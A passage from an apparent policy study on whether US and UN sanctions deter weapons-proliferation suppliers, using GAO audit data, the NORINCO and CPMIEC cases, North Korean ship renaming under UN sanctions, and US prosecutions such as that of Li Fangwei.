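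Sanctions that harm the public may not even weaken the government they target. Sabatini and Isard note that some sanctions have left the governments they were meant to punish in control of more of the economy. Kilcrease warns that too much pressure can harden a target's resolve, and lists serious civilian harm as one sign that pressure has become counterproductive.

Holding the penalty in reserve answers part of this objection, because nobody pays the tariff if the threat works. The enforcing state can also start with measures that fall mostly on the government, such as a halt to arms sales, and leave food aid and ordinary trade alone. Allowing the missile trade to continue would hurt people too if the missiles were ever used. But a threat has to be carried out now and then to stay believable, so some bystanders will be hurt. The case for accepting that harm is much weaker when the government,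 like Arden's, could not have stopped the sale.

The diplomatic harm is harder to avoid. Once Washington threatens the government, a case about one exporter becomes a dispute between two states, and Washington has to weigh it against everything else it wants from that country. Threatening the government over every gyroscope sale would be absurd. The threat makes more sense for large or repeated sales, after the government has received the evidence and ignored it. Even then, Washington may decide that it needs Belmark's help elsewhere and continue listing companies instead. If Belmark expects this, it will estimate the chance of a tariff at well below 16 percent.

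## Do sanctioned companies stop? The record of US laws against repeat offenders

If the US sanctions companies but not their governments, much depends on whether those companies stop. In *Iran Sanctions* (2007), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the use of INKSNA, the law on weapons-related transfers to or from Iran, North Korea and Syria. GAO counted 111 penalties in Iran-related cases since the first version of the law passed in 2000, 52 of them against Chinese parties. More than 30 percent of the cases involved a party that the State Department had penalized more than once. Some parties, mostly Chinese firms, had received three or more penalties.

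That 30 percent is a share of cases, and the share of companies that are repeat offenders is smaller. Suppose the department penalizes 70 companies once each and another ten three times each. Repeat offenders would then account for 30 of the 100 cases but only ten of the 80 companies.

GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2015) comes closer to a count of companies. From 2006 to May 2015, the State Department penalized 82 foreign persons under INKSNA, about one in five of them (17) more than once. The true share may be higher, because GAO's yearly figures also add up to 82, which suggests it counted some persons twice. If so, there were at most 65 persons, and at least a quarter were repeat offenders.

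| Location of penalized party | Penalties 2001–2007 (Iran-related cases) | Penalties 2008–2014 (Iran, North Korea and Syria) |
|---|---|---|
| China | 52 | 22 |
| North Korea | 9 | 6 |
| Syria | 8 | 10 |
| Russia | 7 | 5 |
| Sudan | 3 | 9 |
| All others | 32 | 30 |
| Total | 111 | 82 |

The periods aren't fully comparable, because the later one includes trade with North Korea and Syria, as well as 17 parties in Iran itself, which are recipients rather than foreign suppliers. Still, the Chinese share fell from almost half to about a quarter. Most of that drop came early. Chinese parties received 46 of the 81 penalties under the original law, but only six of the 30 that followed in 2006 and 2007, after Congress had added Syria.

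### What a second penalty can mean

A repeat penalty suggests that the first one failed to deter the company. A State Department official told GAO that the department imposed repeat penalties for new proliferation activities and was not just renewing old penalties. Officials also conceded that the penalties might matter little to some companies, and that repeat cases might illustrate this.

The law also does little to punish a second sale more than the first. Officials said they generally did not consider additional penalties for repeat offenders, though some of those companies also faced sanctions under other laws. Suppose a company's two-year penalty runs until December 2016, and the department penalizes it again in June 2016. The new penalty ends in June 2018, so the second offense adds 18 months of restrictions that had already failed to stop the company.

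But companies reappear partly because INKSNA penalties expire after two years. A company that makes one forbidden sale every three years gets a new penalty each time. The same company would appear only once on the Entity List, where listings have no expiry date.

Better detection can also produce repeat penalties. State Department staff told GAO that they assessed as many as 60,000 intelligence reports every six months, and they presumably knew to look for firms they had already caught. The department's willingness to impose penalties changed too. In *Exploring the Changing Role of Chinese Entities in WMD Proliferation* (2016), Salisbury and Jones of King's College London attribute much of the rise in penalties after 2001 to John Bolton, then the department's under secretary for arms control. Bolton said that the use of sanctions had grown by about 400 percent within three years. He left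 the post in 2005, and his successors used sanctions less. So the 2007 count comes largely from years when Washington was unusually eager to penalize companies, and the later decline doesn't show that Chinese firms had stopped selling.

Other features of the law hide repeat offenders or leave successes out of the count. A company that reopens under a new name looks like a first offender, and one Chinese businessman, Li Fangwei, ran a series of such companies. The department also sometimes drops a case because the home government has prosecuted the supplier. That may be the best outcome available, but it isn't counted as a penalized company that stopped.

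The Iran-Iraq Arms Nonproliferation Act of 1992 is stricter and might have produced fewer doubtful cases, but it led to very few cases overall. It applies only to suppliers who contribute "knowingly and materially" to certain Iranian weapons programs. According to GAO, the State Department used it 12 times in 2002 and 2003, mostly against Chinese parties, and then stopped, mainly because officials found it hard to prove what the suppliers knew. INKSNA requires only credible information to name a party in a report, a standard Congress intended to be very low.

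### Penalties that arrive years late

Some offenders penalized more than once may not have offended again after their first penalty, because penalties can come years after the transfers. The State Department can't impose INKSNA penalties on a party until it has named that party in a report to Congress. The law requires a report every six months, but the department delivered only six of the 18 due between 2006 and 2014. On average, the penalties came 28 months after the end of the year in which officials learned of the transfers.

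Suppose officials learn that a company sold missile parts in 2011 and again in 2013. The report covering 2011 came out in December 2014, and the report covering 2013 came out in June 2016. The company could therefore receive two penalties, 18 months apart, even if it sold nothing after the first penalty.

GAO attributed the delay partly to the State Department's practice of handling each year's cases together, so one difficult case held up the rest. Diplomacy also slowed decisions. For the 2011 cases, the Deputy Secretary of State took more than a year to decide whom to name and penalize.

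GAO warned that such delays could make the threat less credible. The delay alone probably matters little to a company like Alder, the instrument maker with large American sales. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $100 million loss that comes three years late is equivalent to losing about $75 million today. With a 10 percent chance of a listing, Alder still expects to lose $7.5 million by taking a $2 million order, so it refuses. The delay matters much more to a trader who expects to close the firm within three years, or to a sales manager who expects to have changed jobs by then.

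State Department officials replied that the threat of sanctions can work before the report is finished. They can tell the home government what they know and ask it to act, and a supplier avoids the penalty if its government has already punished it meaningfully. This defense is reasonable, but GAO did not report how often this happened.

The delays continued after the audit, and GAO eventually closed its recommendation as "not implemented". In its last update, from 2019, GAO said the department had cut the delay to between 18 and 20 months, but the dates in that update imply a delay of about 28 months. The report on 2015 reached Congress in April 2018 and the report on 2016 in May 2019, each about 28 months after the end of the year it covered.

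The State Department was still using the law in January 2026, when it penalized six parties, only one of which, Futech Co. Ltd, was Chinese. The penalties also cover any successor or subsidiary of the five organizations among the six. The department's notice doesn't date or describe the parties' transfers or mention any earlier penalties, so readers can't tell from it how long the penalties took or how many of the six were repeat offenders.

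### Nobody followed the companies

The most important finding in GAO's 2007 audit is that the State Department had never systematically reviewed whether the parties it penalized under INKSNA stopped their sales to Iran. The law did not require such a review. Officials knew of some firms that had stopped after a penalty, but their evidence was mainly anecdotal.

So the companies penalized only once, which are most of those on the list, can't simply be counted as successes. Salisbury and Jones suggest that a single penalty may have changed a company's behavior, but the company may also have closed, changed its name, hidden its sales better or never planned a second sale. A proper test would follow every penalized company and its successors for several years and compare them with similar suppliers that Washington knew about but didn't penalize.

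GAO recommended that Congress consider requiring an assessment of all the Iran sanctions, including whether repeat violators had ended their sales. The Treasury replied that it already assessed its own financial sanctions, in studies it did not publish. In its reply, Stuart Levey, the under secretary who ran those sanctions, also argued that the value of frozen assets is a poor measure of success because the isolation and damaged reputation that follow a listing usually matter more.

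Matthew Levitt, a former Treasury official, made a broader objection in the Washington Institute's *GAO Misleads on Iran Sanctions* (2008). He agreed that the government should do more to measure the effects of sanctions. But he thought GAO was wrong to lump older sanctions together with the targeted financial measures Washington adopted in 2006, and so had little to say about the newer measures. As evidence that the newer measures were working, he pointed to a large bank in Bahrain that had suspended its business with Iran that same week.

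Levitt's objection has merit for Iran's economy, which takes up much of the audit, but it is weaker for the record on suppliers. By October 2007 Washington had listed 53 parties with ties to Iranian proliferation under Executive Order 13382, the main order for blocking the assets of weapons suppliers. Forty-eight were Iranian companies, people or overseas units of Iranian banks, and four were Chinese. The new measures may have been much stronger than INKSNA, but Washington had rarely used them against the foreign companies that INKSNA had failed to stop.

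### NORINCO

Without systematic tracking, the best evidence comes from individual companies. Two Chinese state-owned arms exporters are useful to compare because the US government barred both from selling to the United States for helping Iran's missile program, under the same executive order and within a few months of each other in 2003.

In May 2003, the Bush administration banned NORINCO, which makes weapons and a wide range of civilian goods, from exporting to the United States for two years. The company had already received other penalties. The Washington Times (2003) reported that this was the first such ban on a Chinese firm, and that officials expected it to cost NORINCO "hundreds of millions" of dollars a year in lost sales. China's foreign ministry said NORINCO had done nothing wrong, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that follows weapons policy.

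The loss seems to have been smaller than officials predicted, but still large. Salisbury and Jones report that NORINCO's American sales fell by $100 million a year under sanctions. The company's own officials put the total cost at $200 million up to 2006.

NORINCO responded by building an internal compliance program to check orders and customers against Chinese, American and other export rules. In 2007 it told American diplomats that it was giving up sales to Iran. An employee in charge of Iranian sales, who was angry at losing his bonuses, was "causing lots of trouble" until senior managers stepped in. By 2008 an executive was offering the company's help with education and lobbying on export control.

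The Treasury took NORINCO off the import-ban list on May 27, 2005, as OFAC's *Change to nonproliferation listing* (2005) records. The ban's two-year term had ended four days earlier, so it may simply have expired. Other sanctions continued until 2007, according to Salisbury and Jones. Two years later the company's American sales had recovered to almost $70 million, including garden lanterns and parts for wind turbines.

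NORINCO had good reason to tell American diplomats that it had reformed, so its claim is weak evidence, but the sanctions record gives it some support. In Salisbury and Jones's data, which count subsidiaries separately, the other exporter, CPMIEC, received every penalty imposed on a Chinese state-owned company between 2006 and 2013. NORINCO had been a repeat offender, so repeated penalties don't prove that a company will never stop.

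### CPMIEC

The China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation (CPMIEC) sells missiles and missile technology. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks weapons suppliers, traced the company's history in *Chinese Companies Evade U.S. Trade Ban*. The United States first penalized CPMIEC in 1991 for selling missile equipment to Pakistan, and from 2002 it penalized the company almost every year for sales to Iran. CPMIEC's goods could still enter the American market until July 2003, when the State Department banned their import. In June 2006 the United States added blocking sanctions.

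Both measures automatically covered CPMIEC's subsidiaries, but its Shanghai Pudong unit sent at least 303 shipments to or through the United States between 2006 and November 2009, according to shipping records. The cargo included car parts, textiles and pet toys. Shipments rose from 79 in 2006, the company's first year under blocking sanctions, to 94 in 2008.

Other accounts give lower totals. The Washington Times (2010) reported 250 shipments to 42 American destinations. The Wisconsin Project's list of American buyers adds up to 253, including ten shipments from a second CPMIEC unit in Fuzhou. The figure of 303 also includes goods that only passed through American ports, which probably explains the difference.

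The evasion was unsophisticated. The Shanghai unit shipped mostly as "China JMM", in which "JM" stands for *jing-mi*, the Chinese word for precision. China's commerce ministry published the unit's Chinese and English names side by side on its website. When the researchers emailed to ask whether both names belonged to the same firm, a company representative said yes. The Fuzhou unit changed its name to Sharp Industrial in 2005 but kept its address, telephone number and website text.

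An American importer who checked "China JMM" against the government's lists would have found no match, because the government had never published the names of CPMIEC's subsidiaries. The Wisconsin Project gave its findings to the Treasury's sanctions office in mid-December 2009, and the office added China JMM to its list on December 31.

In April 2006 the office assigned the equivalent of only about three full-time employees to all proliferation sanctions. The Wisconsin Project reviewed Treasury penalties since 2003 and found no American company that had paid one for violating the ban on CPMIEC. Adam Szubin, the office's director, replied that dealings between US banks and banned parties are often accidental and quickly corrected, and that his office aggressively pursues companies that knowingly break the rules. Most of these importers probably didn't know whom they were buying from, but their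 dealings don't seem to have been corrected quickly, since the shipments went on for four years.

### Why one company changed and the other did not

Exposure to the American market explains part of the difference. NORINCO, like Alder, had large civilian sales to lose. Officials at other Chinese state-owned companies told Salisbury and Jones that US sanctions had first made them interested in compliance programs. In a 2011 survey of British companies, over a quarter also called fear of American blacklists a main reason for doing more than British law required.

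A third Chinese company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also fits this explanation. It launches satellites for foreign customers. Washington imposed blocking sanctions on it in June 2006, the same month it imposed them on CPMIEC. The Treasury removed the company from its sanctions list two years later, according to a State Department note that Scoop published as *Sanctions Lifted From China Great Wall Ind. Corp* (2008). A company that needs international customers has a strong reason to get off that list, though the removal alone doesn't prove that China Great Wall had changed.

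But CPMIEC had American customers too. The shipping records don't give the value of its sales, so it may have had less to lose than NORINCO. Or the law may have put many of its sales at risk, but it lost few of them. In the deterrence condition, *L* is the loss the company expects, even if the law threatens a larger one. If the company can keep its American buyers by shipping under a subsidiary's name, *L* is small even under a total ban.

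Poor enforcement therefore seems to explain much of CPMIEC's case. The comparison with NORINCO is incomplete, because the Wisconsin Project did not publish a similar search for NORINCO's subsidiaries, some of which may also have evaded the ban. But NORINCO's reported losses suggest that its subsidiaries did not make up for most of the sales it lost.

A third possibility is that NORINCO reformed because the Chinese government ordered it to. China adopted much stronger export control laws in 2002, and the Communist Party appoints the heads of large state-owned companies. NORINCO told American diplomats that its compliance program was an obligation to the Chinese government. The American import ban followed the new laws within about a year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the reform.

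CPMIEC had the same owner as NORINCO and was under the same laws, so general orders can't explain why it behaved differently. Beijing may have pressed NORINCO harder in private, or protected CPMIEC because it valued the missile trade, but there is little public evidence of either. In 2010 American officials blamed continuing Chinese sales to Iran on weak enforcement rather than government approval, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Firms Continue to Evade Iran Sanctions* (2010). They were describing Chinese suppliers in general, so their view doesn't establish whether Beijing protected CPMIEC.

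Deterrence may also depend on how well managers control their employees. The deterrence condition treats a company as one decision maker, but a salesperson can earn a bonus on a sale that gets the company penalized. NORINCO's managers had to overrule an employee whose pay depended on business with Iran. An American diplomatic cable suggests that a CPMIEC official personally arranged one sale of missile guidance parts to Iran. If so, even a large loss for CPMIEC might not have stopped him unless his managers knew about the sale and had a reason to prevent it. Salisbury and Jones found that compliance officers at Chinese state-owned companies often struggle to get money and support from senior management.

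## New names and front companies: how designated companies survive UN sanctions

CPMIEC kept shipping to the United States partly because American importers couldn't find its subsidiaries on any list. UN sanctions should be harder to evade this way, because every member state must freeze the assets of a listed company, including whatever it controls under other names. North Korea is the best-documented test, because a UN Panel of Experts investigated companies on the North Korea list from 2009 to 2024 and reported what they did after being listed.

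Most companies on that list are North Korean, so they belong to the recipient state. But they bought, sold and shipped through other countries, whose governments had to decide whether to act against them and their foreign partners.

### How the UN lists a company

The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006 and set up a committee of all 15 Council members to oversee them. A government that wants a company listed sends the committee a statement of its case. According to the UN Security Council's *Sanctions List Materials*, the statement must explain how the company meets the criteria, present the evidence and describe any connection to companies already on the list. The government should also give details that help officials elsewhere recognize the company, such as addresses, bank accounts, subsidiaries, fronts and former names.

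The committee decides by consensus, and its members normally have five working days to object. A member can also place a hold on a proposal, which delays the decision without rejecting it. Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018) puts the usual limit on a hold at six months, with up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. If word of the proposal gets out, the company can use that time to move its assets.

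The Council can bypass the committee by naming companies in a resolution. That takes nine votes, but any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Neither route can add a Chinese or Russian company to the sanctions list if its government objects.

Once a company is on the list, each government must freeze the assets in its territory that the company owns or controls "directly or indirectly", according to the text of Resolution 1718 reproduced in a Hong Kong Legislative Council paper. This is broader than the Entity List, whose rule on majority-owned affiliates Washington has suspended. But the UN has no officers who can seize a ship or close a bank account, so national officials have to find the assets and work out who controls them, and they need a domestic law that lets them act.

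UN sanctions listings often omit some of a company's names. In its 2016 report (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2016), the Panel noted that lists of aliases are never complete, partly because Korean names can be written in Latin letters in several ways. For example, the Council listed Korea Complex Equipment Import Corporation in 2013, but the company had used another English name since at least 2001, and the Panel was still asking the committee to add that name in 2016.

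### Thirteen ships change hands

Ocean Maritime Management (OMM) operated cargo ships under North Korea's transport ministry. In July 2013 Panama stopped one of them, the Chong Chon Gang, on its way home from Cuba. The ship was carrying weapons, including two MiG-21 fighter jets, under thousands of tonnes of sugar, according to *N.Korea shipping firm skirts sanctions by renaming ships* (Charbonneau and Nichols, Reuters). The UN sanctions committee added OMM to its list on July 28, 2014.

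OMM controlled 14 active ships at the time. By December 10, 13 of them had new names, owners and managers, according to the Panel's 2015 report (UN Security Council, *Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2015). Each ship went to a separate company, usually one named after the ship. The Hwang Gum San 2, for instance, became the Hui Chon and passed to Huichon Shipping. Two firms took over management of 11 of the 13. North Korea's embassy in London reported the changes to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and OMM disappeared from the IMO's database.

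OMM seems to have prepared for the listing. Both of the main management firms were founded before the designation, one of them three months before, and so were three of the 13 new owners. OMM also had practice, since it had controlled ships through single-ship companies for years and several of its ships had changed registration together in October 2006, the month of North Korea's first nuclear test.

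The Panel could still trace the ships because each kept its IMO number, a permanent identifier. The bigger problem was that governments did little to enforce the sanctions. After the listing, 12 of the 14 ships turned up in or near foreign ports, and port authorities inspected six of them. When the Panel finished its 2015 report, it knew of no government that had frozen any of them.

### What governments did about the ships

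Mexico was the first exception. The Mu Du Bong had run aground on a reef off the Mexican coast two weeks before the committee listed OMM, and Mexico was holding it over the environmental damage. Mexico asked the committee whether the asset freeze applied to the ship, and froze it after the committee said in May 2015 that it did. The Mu Du Bong was the only one of the 14 ships that had not changed its name or owner.

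Even then, it took a lot of evidence to show that OMM controlled the ship. On paper, the owner was Mudubong Shipping. A North Korean working from a Thai company in Bangkok handled the ship's affairs before and after the designation. The Thai company told the Panel that Thai citizens owned all its shares, that OMM had no authority over it and that its client was Mudubong Shipping. The Panel relied on a 2014 contract naming OMM as the ship's manager, several years of port inspection records and email accounts that OMM staff had shared. A port official with a ship in the harbor for two days would rarely have any of this. Single-ship companies are also common in legitimate shipping, where they limit the owner's liability, so the ownership structure proves little.

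The Hui Chon anchored off the Japanese port of Sakaiminato for four days in March 2015 to shelter from bad weather. Japan told the Panel that it had no legal power to act because the ship had a right of innocent passage through its waters and had never entered the port, where Japan would have had jurisdiction.

In January 2016 Russia wrote that it had no proof that some of the ships were connected to OMM, and that it would apply sanctions to the new companies once the committee had listed them. The Panel replied that states were already required to freeze the assets of companies acting for OMM. The Panel was right about the text of the resolutions, and under Russia's approach a listed company could escape sanctions by registering a new one. But a government that seizes property from an unlisted company may have to defend the seizure in court, so it was reasonable to ask for proof.

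In August and September 2014, Chinese maritime courts in Wuhan and Qingdao arrested several vessels operated by Mirae, a shipping business in Hong Kong and Shenzhen that had fallen behind on its payments. In its 2016 report to the UN Security Council, the Panel concluded that Mirae was acting for OMM. North Korea responded to the arrests by detaining ships that belonged to Mirae's creditors. In December 2014 the two sides released each other's ships, and the creditors wrote off Mirae's debts and gave up another vessel.

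The Chinese courts were handling a private debt and may not have known who was behind Mirae. But five months after its listing, OMM had come out of the dispute with more ships than before, because its government had taken hostages for it. A listed company without a state behind it could not have gained ships this way.

### Naming the ships themselves

In 2015, the Panel asked the committee to list 34 of OMM's shell companies. Listing them would have helped, but new companies are easy to create. Suppose that registering a new owner takes a month and getting it onto the UN list takes nine. A ship that changes owners after every listing would then spend only one month in ten under a listed owner.

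In March 2016 the Council targeted the ships instead. Resolution 2270 identified 31 of them as resources that OMM controlled or operated, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual. Port officials could now check a ship's IMO number against the list rather than work out who owned it. The Philippine Bureau of Customs' *United Nations Security Council Res. No. 2270* (2016) passed the new rules on to customs officers. The resolution also listed Chongchongang Shipping, the former owner of the ship that Panama had stopped, but that ship had been sailing under another name, with another registered owner, since 2014.

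The change came 19 months after OMM's designation. By early 2016 the Panel was following 15 OMM ships, the original 14 and one identified later. Nine were still in service, two had been scrapped and two more seemed likely to be. Ships are scrapped for many reasons, so these losses are weak evidence of the sanctions' effect.

Some operators reacted when their ships were named. On March 21, 2016, less than three weeks after the resolution, the committee took four ships off the list. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Committee Established Pursuant to Resolution 1718 (2006) Removes Names* (2016) mentions "new measures" to establish confidence that OMM did not control the ships, but doesn't describe the measures. The committee removed five more ships in December, according to a European Union regulation (2017).

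Some of these nine ships may never have belonged on the list. But a government had reported one of the first four, the foreign-flagged Grand Karo, as under OMM's control in June 2015. If its operators cut ties with OMM to use foreign ports again, they behaved much like Alder, the instrument maker with a large legitimate business to protect.

### Staff who stay abroad

Sales offices can also survive a listing. The Panel confirmed that the Syria representative of Korea Tangun Trading Corporation, a UN-listed company, played a key role in a 2012 shipment of ballistic missile parts and related goods, which South Korea seized. Two governments also reported that he was working in the Chinese city of Shenyang for Ryungseng Trading Corporation, another name for Tangun, so he seems to have kept working despite the listing and the seizure.

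The arms exporter KOMID, also on the UN list, is a less certain case. In January 2015 the US Treasury sanctioned two North Koreans as KOMID's representatives in Namibia. Both were accredited diplomats who had spent most of their time since 2012 in the Namibian capital. Namibia said it knew of no link to KOMID, but it ended their diplomatic status, asked North Korea to recall them and put them on an immigration stop list. The Panel could not confirm that they worked for KOMID.

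If they did, a US penalty on two named people achieved something the UN listing of their employer had not. Namibia could look up two names in its visa records far more easily than search for everyone who might be working for KOMID. Other governments gave US listings no weight. Russia, for example, told the Panel that it opposed answering any inquiry based on unilateral sanctions.

In its 2015 report to the UN Security Council, the Panel found that North Korean networks could replace shell companies quickly, but the few people who set them up and ran them often stayed for years. Since 2016, governments have had to expel foreigners who work for listed companies and close those companies' offices, according to the UN Security Council's page on the committee. This also depends on governments carrying out their duty, and the Panel's 2019 report, *Note by the President of the Security Council*,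 described representatives of North Korean banks working in at least five countries "with seeming impunity".

### Companies whose home state has a veto

The committee's page listed 75 companies and other organizations in 2024. The committee had added 21 of them on a single day, March 30, 2018, for smuggling oil and coal by sea. The UN Security Council's *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Adds 22 Entries to Its Sanctions List* (2018) gives addresses in North Korea for 12 of those companies and in China for five, including three in Hong Kong. Singapore, Panama, Samoa and the Marshall Islands had one each.

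Third-country companies had rarely appeared on the list before. One exception was Leader (Hong Kong) International, which the Council listed in 2013. The Panel found that Leader's director kept doing business through a company in the Chinese port of Dalian.

The 2018 list was the result of bargaining. As Nichols reported for Reuters, the United States asked the committee in late February to sanction 27 companies and 33 ships. China delayed the request on March 2 without giving a reason. Four weeks later, Washington proposed a shorter list of 21 companies and 27 ships, which the committee approved the next day. The public record doesn't show which companies Washington dropped or whether any of them were Chinese.

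So a veto does not protect every company in the country that holds it. China let the committee list five companies on its territory while it was also voting for tougher sanctions on North Korea. But these were shipping firms, two of which shared a room in a Hong Kong office building. China probably lost little by giving them up, and it could have blocked the listing if the United States had named a large bank or a state arms exporter.

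The number of proposals China blocks is a poor measure of how many companies it protects, because Washington has little reason to propose a name it expects China to reject. By 2007, the State Department had imposed 52 penalties on Chinese parties in Iran-related cases. That figure gives only a rough sense of how far the count of blocked proposals falls short, because the UN list concerns North Korea. For companies whose home state has a veto, the UN list can only add to penalties that other governments impose themselves.

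A listing did not always stop further smuggling, even where the home state had no veto. The company from Singapore, Yuk Tung Energy, managed a tanker that the committee also banned from ports worldwide. Within two months the tanker was broadcasting the identity of a different ship, which was anchored more than 7,000 miles away. In November 2018 a government reported that the tanker had met another tanker two weeks earlier for a suspected illegal fuel transfer. The Panel's 2019 report to the UN Security Council puts the cargo at about 57,600 barrels, worth $5.7 million. American and Singaporean banks handled the payments and a British insurer covered one of the ships, apparently without knowing what was going on.

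The Panel also found owners who had deceived the IMO into issuing new numbers for their ships. By 2018, smugglers could thus get around the listing of ships by IMO number, which had looked like a good answer to renaming after the numbers made OMM's fleet traceable.

### The end of the Panel

The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year, so any permanent member could end it by blocking its renewal. The mandate expired on April 30, 2024. The sanctions have no expiry date, so governments must still freeze the assets of listed companies, but the Panel no longer tells the committee where those assets are.

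The 1718 Sanctions Committee's page shows no companies added to its list between March 2018 and 2024. In March 2024 the committee amended one entry because North Korea's defense ministry had a new name (UN Security Council, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Amends One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2024), but it made no similar change to keep up with new front companies.

Without the Panel, a government can also reject the evidence against a company more easily. In September 2018 the United States told the committee that North Korea had imported far more fuel than the sanctions allowed. Russia dismissed the American information as fragmentary and said the committee needed "a full investigation and corresponding conclusions of the Panel of Experts" before it could stop further deliveries. The Panel no longer exists, so it could not carry out such an investigation today.

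## Criminal charges against procurement agents and executives

Prosecutors can charge the people who run front companies, and those people are much harder to replace than the companies. They can also charge employees whose bonuses depend on forbidden sales and who may care little about penalties on their employer.

Criminal charges can add to a sanctions listing even before anyone is convicted. Officials can keep much of the evidence behind a listing secret, but an indictment describes specific acts, often with dates, payments and company names that banks and other governments can check. Interpol, the international police organization, can circulate a Red Notice, the closest thing to an international arrest warrant. If the suspect travels to one of the more than 100 countries that have extradition treaties with the United States, Washington can request the suspect's arrest and extradition.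 Prosecutors can also seize money.

*The Long Arm* (2019), by Aaron Arnold and Daniel Salisbury of Harvard's Belfer Center, is the fullest account of how these prosecutions work. It is based on court records and interviews with American law enforcement officials.

### How a foreign sale becomes an American crime

Suppose a trader in China sells Chinese graphite to an Iranian missile factory. Normally the United States couldn't prosecute him, because no American took part. But suppose the Iranians pay in dollars, and their bank and the trader's bank each keep a correspondent account at a bank in New York. The New York bank moves the money by debiting one account and crediting the other, so part of the sale takes place in the United States. If the trader is under blocking sanctions, the New York bank has handled a forbidden payment. If he used a front company to conceal his role and get the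 payment through, prosecutors can also charge him with defrauding the bank.

Prosecutors can also bring charges over American goods that have left the country, because US export rules still apply to them. Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, supplied an Iranian firm involved in uranium enrichment. To buy American pressure transducers, which enrichment centrifuges need, he named Chinese front companies as the users. He then sent the transducers to Iran.

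Both routes can fail. Birch Trading, the invented firm, takes payment in local currency, so prosecutors have no dollar payment to seize or base charges on. If its gyroscopes also contain nothing American, the United States can blacklist Birch but probably can't indict anyone.

A law passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks also lets American courts reach money held abroad by treating a deposit in a foreign bank as if it were in that bank's correspondent account in the United States. If the trader has $5 million in a bank in Dalian, a US court can take $5 million from the Dalian bank's account in New York. The bank then has a strong reason to recover the money from the trader. Prosecutors don't need a conviction; they only have to show that the money was more likely than not connected to a crime. The Belfer Center study found only four such seizures against weapons procurement networks,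 partly because prosecutors worried about relations with the banks' home countries.

Extradition is harder because a country will usually hand over a suspect only for something that is also a crime under its own law, and most American sanctions charges depend on presidential emergency orders that have no equivalent abroad. Prosecutors therefore often add charges such as conspiracy or falsifying documents. Some extradition treaties are also badly out of date. Singapore's treaty with the United States dates from 1935, before nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles existed.

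### Who gets caught

The cases in *The Long Arm* are illustrations, not a sample, and the paper doesn't count how many defendants the United States caught. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Lincy, 2021) describes several more cases. Together, the two sources can't give a success rate, but they show that whether the United States catches a suspect depends heavily on where the suspect goes.

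| Suspect | Alleged trade | Where the suspect was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuyi Sun | Carbon fiber for China | United States | Arrest in 2016 |
| Jiang Guanghou Yan | Military-grade circuits for China | United States | Guilty plea in 2016 |
| Ghobad Ghasempour | Missile-guidance test equipment and other goods for Iran | United States | 42 months in prison |
| Sihai Cheng | Centrifuge parts for Iran | Britain | Extradition and nine years in prison |
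| Nosratollah Tajik | Night-vision goggles for Iran | Britain | Successful appeal against extradition in 2012 |
| Jamshid Ghassemi | Missile-guidance parts for Iran | Thailand | Release in 2008 |
| Yousef Boushvash | Fighter aircraft parts for Iran | Hong Kong | Release, after Beijing stopped the extradition |
| Zongcheng Yi | Centrifuge materials for Iran | Presumably China | Prosecutors gave up in 2020 |
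| Yi Xiong | Ghasempour's partner | Presumably China | Still at large in 2021 |

The two suspects who apparently stayed in China never faced trial. Of the four arrested in other countries, only Cheng reached an American court. The United States may have been partly to blame for the failure to extradite Tajik, a former Iranian ambassador. Britain approved his extradition in 2007, but the United States reportedly didn't respond until 2011, and he won his appeal because the process had taken too long.

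When extradition looks hopeless, American agents sometimes lure a suspect to a place where they can make an arrest. In 2011, Sun contacted a fake aerospace company run by the FBI but broke off because he suspected surveillance. Four years later he contacted it again. In 2016 he flew to the United States, paid the undercover agents $25,000 in cash and explained how he would disguise the shipment.

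Sun had good reason to fear arrest and still took the risk. The Belfer Center study concludes that enforcement against overseas agents seems to have had little deterrent effect. It cites research on crime finding that the certainty of punishment usually deters people more than its severity. In the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. But if people respond more to the chance, a 20-year sentence may do little to deter a trader who expects never to leave China.

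A government can release prisoners or drop charges for reasons unrelated to their cases. In early 2016 the Obama administration released seven Iranian prisoners and dropped charges against 14 other people, saying it did so to free Americans held in Iran. One of the 14 was the Iranian who had obtained pressure transducers through Cheng, who remained in prison.

### Li Fangwei

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, sold graphite, special metals, gyroscopes and accelerometers to Iran's missile program from Dalian, a port in northeastern China. The United States first penalized his company LIMMT in 2004, according to King's College London's *Wanted* (2014). In April 2009 the United States sanctioned Li himself, and on the same day prosecutors in New York County charged him with 118 counts over his use of New York banks (Krzyzaniak, *Karl Lee's Network Lives On*, 2023).

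In April 2014, federal prosecutors brought their own charges against Li, accusing him of moving millions of dollars in prohibited transactions through American financial institutions, and of fraud and money laundering. They also seized $6.8 million through his Chinese banks' correspondent accounts. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest, and the FBI put the only known photograph of him on a wanted poster.

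*Karl Lee, where is he now?* (Liu, 2018) used Chinese court records, company registries and trade data to show that Li, his family and his associates were still exporting dual-use goods to Iran and nearby countries. The State Department sanctioned him 12 times between 2010 and May 2019. Lincy saw no sign that the Chinese government had pressed him to stop.

China may then have jailed Li. A German documentary released in 2023 presented circumstantial evidence that the authorities had arrested him in 2019. His older brother told undercover journalists that he couldn't reach Li, and a neighbor said Li was in jail. American officials who had often talked about Li also went quiet about him around 2019.

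In *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?*, Arnold and Salisbury (2023) think a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing probably led to Li's imprisonment. They credit the American measures with disrupting some of his business and making him much poorer, but not with putting him in prison. The charges may have contributed to his imprisonment by making Washington willing to bargain for it, though no public evidence shows this.

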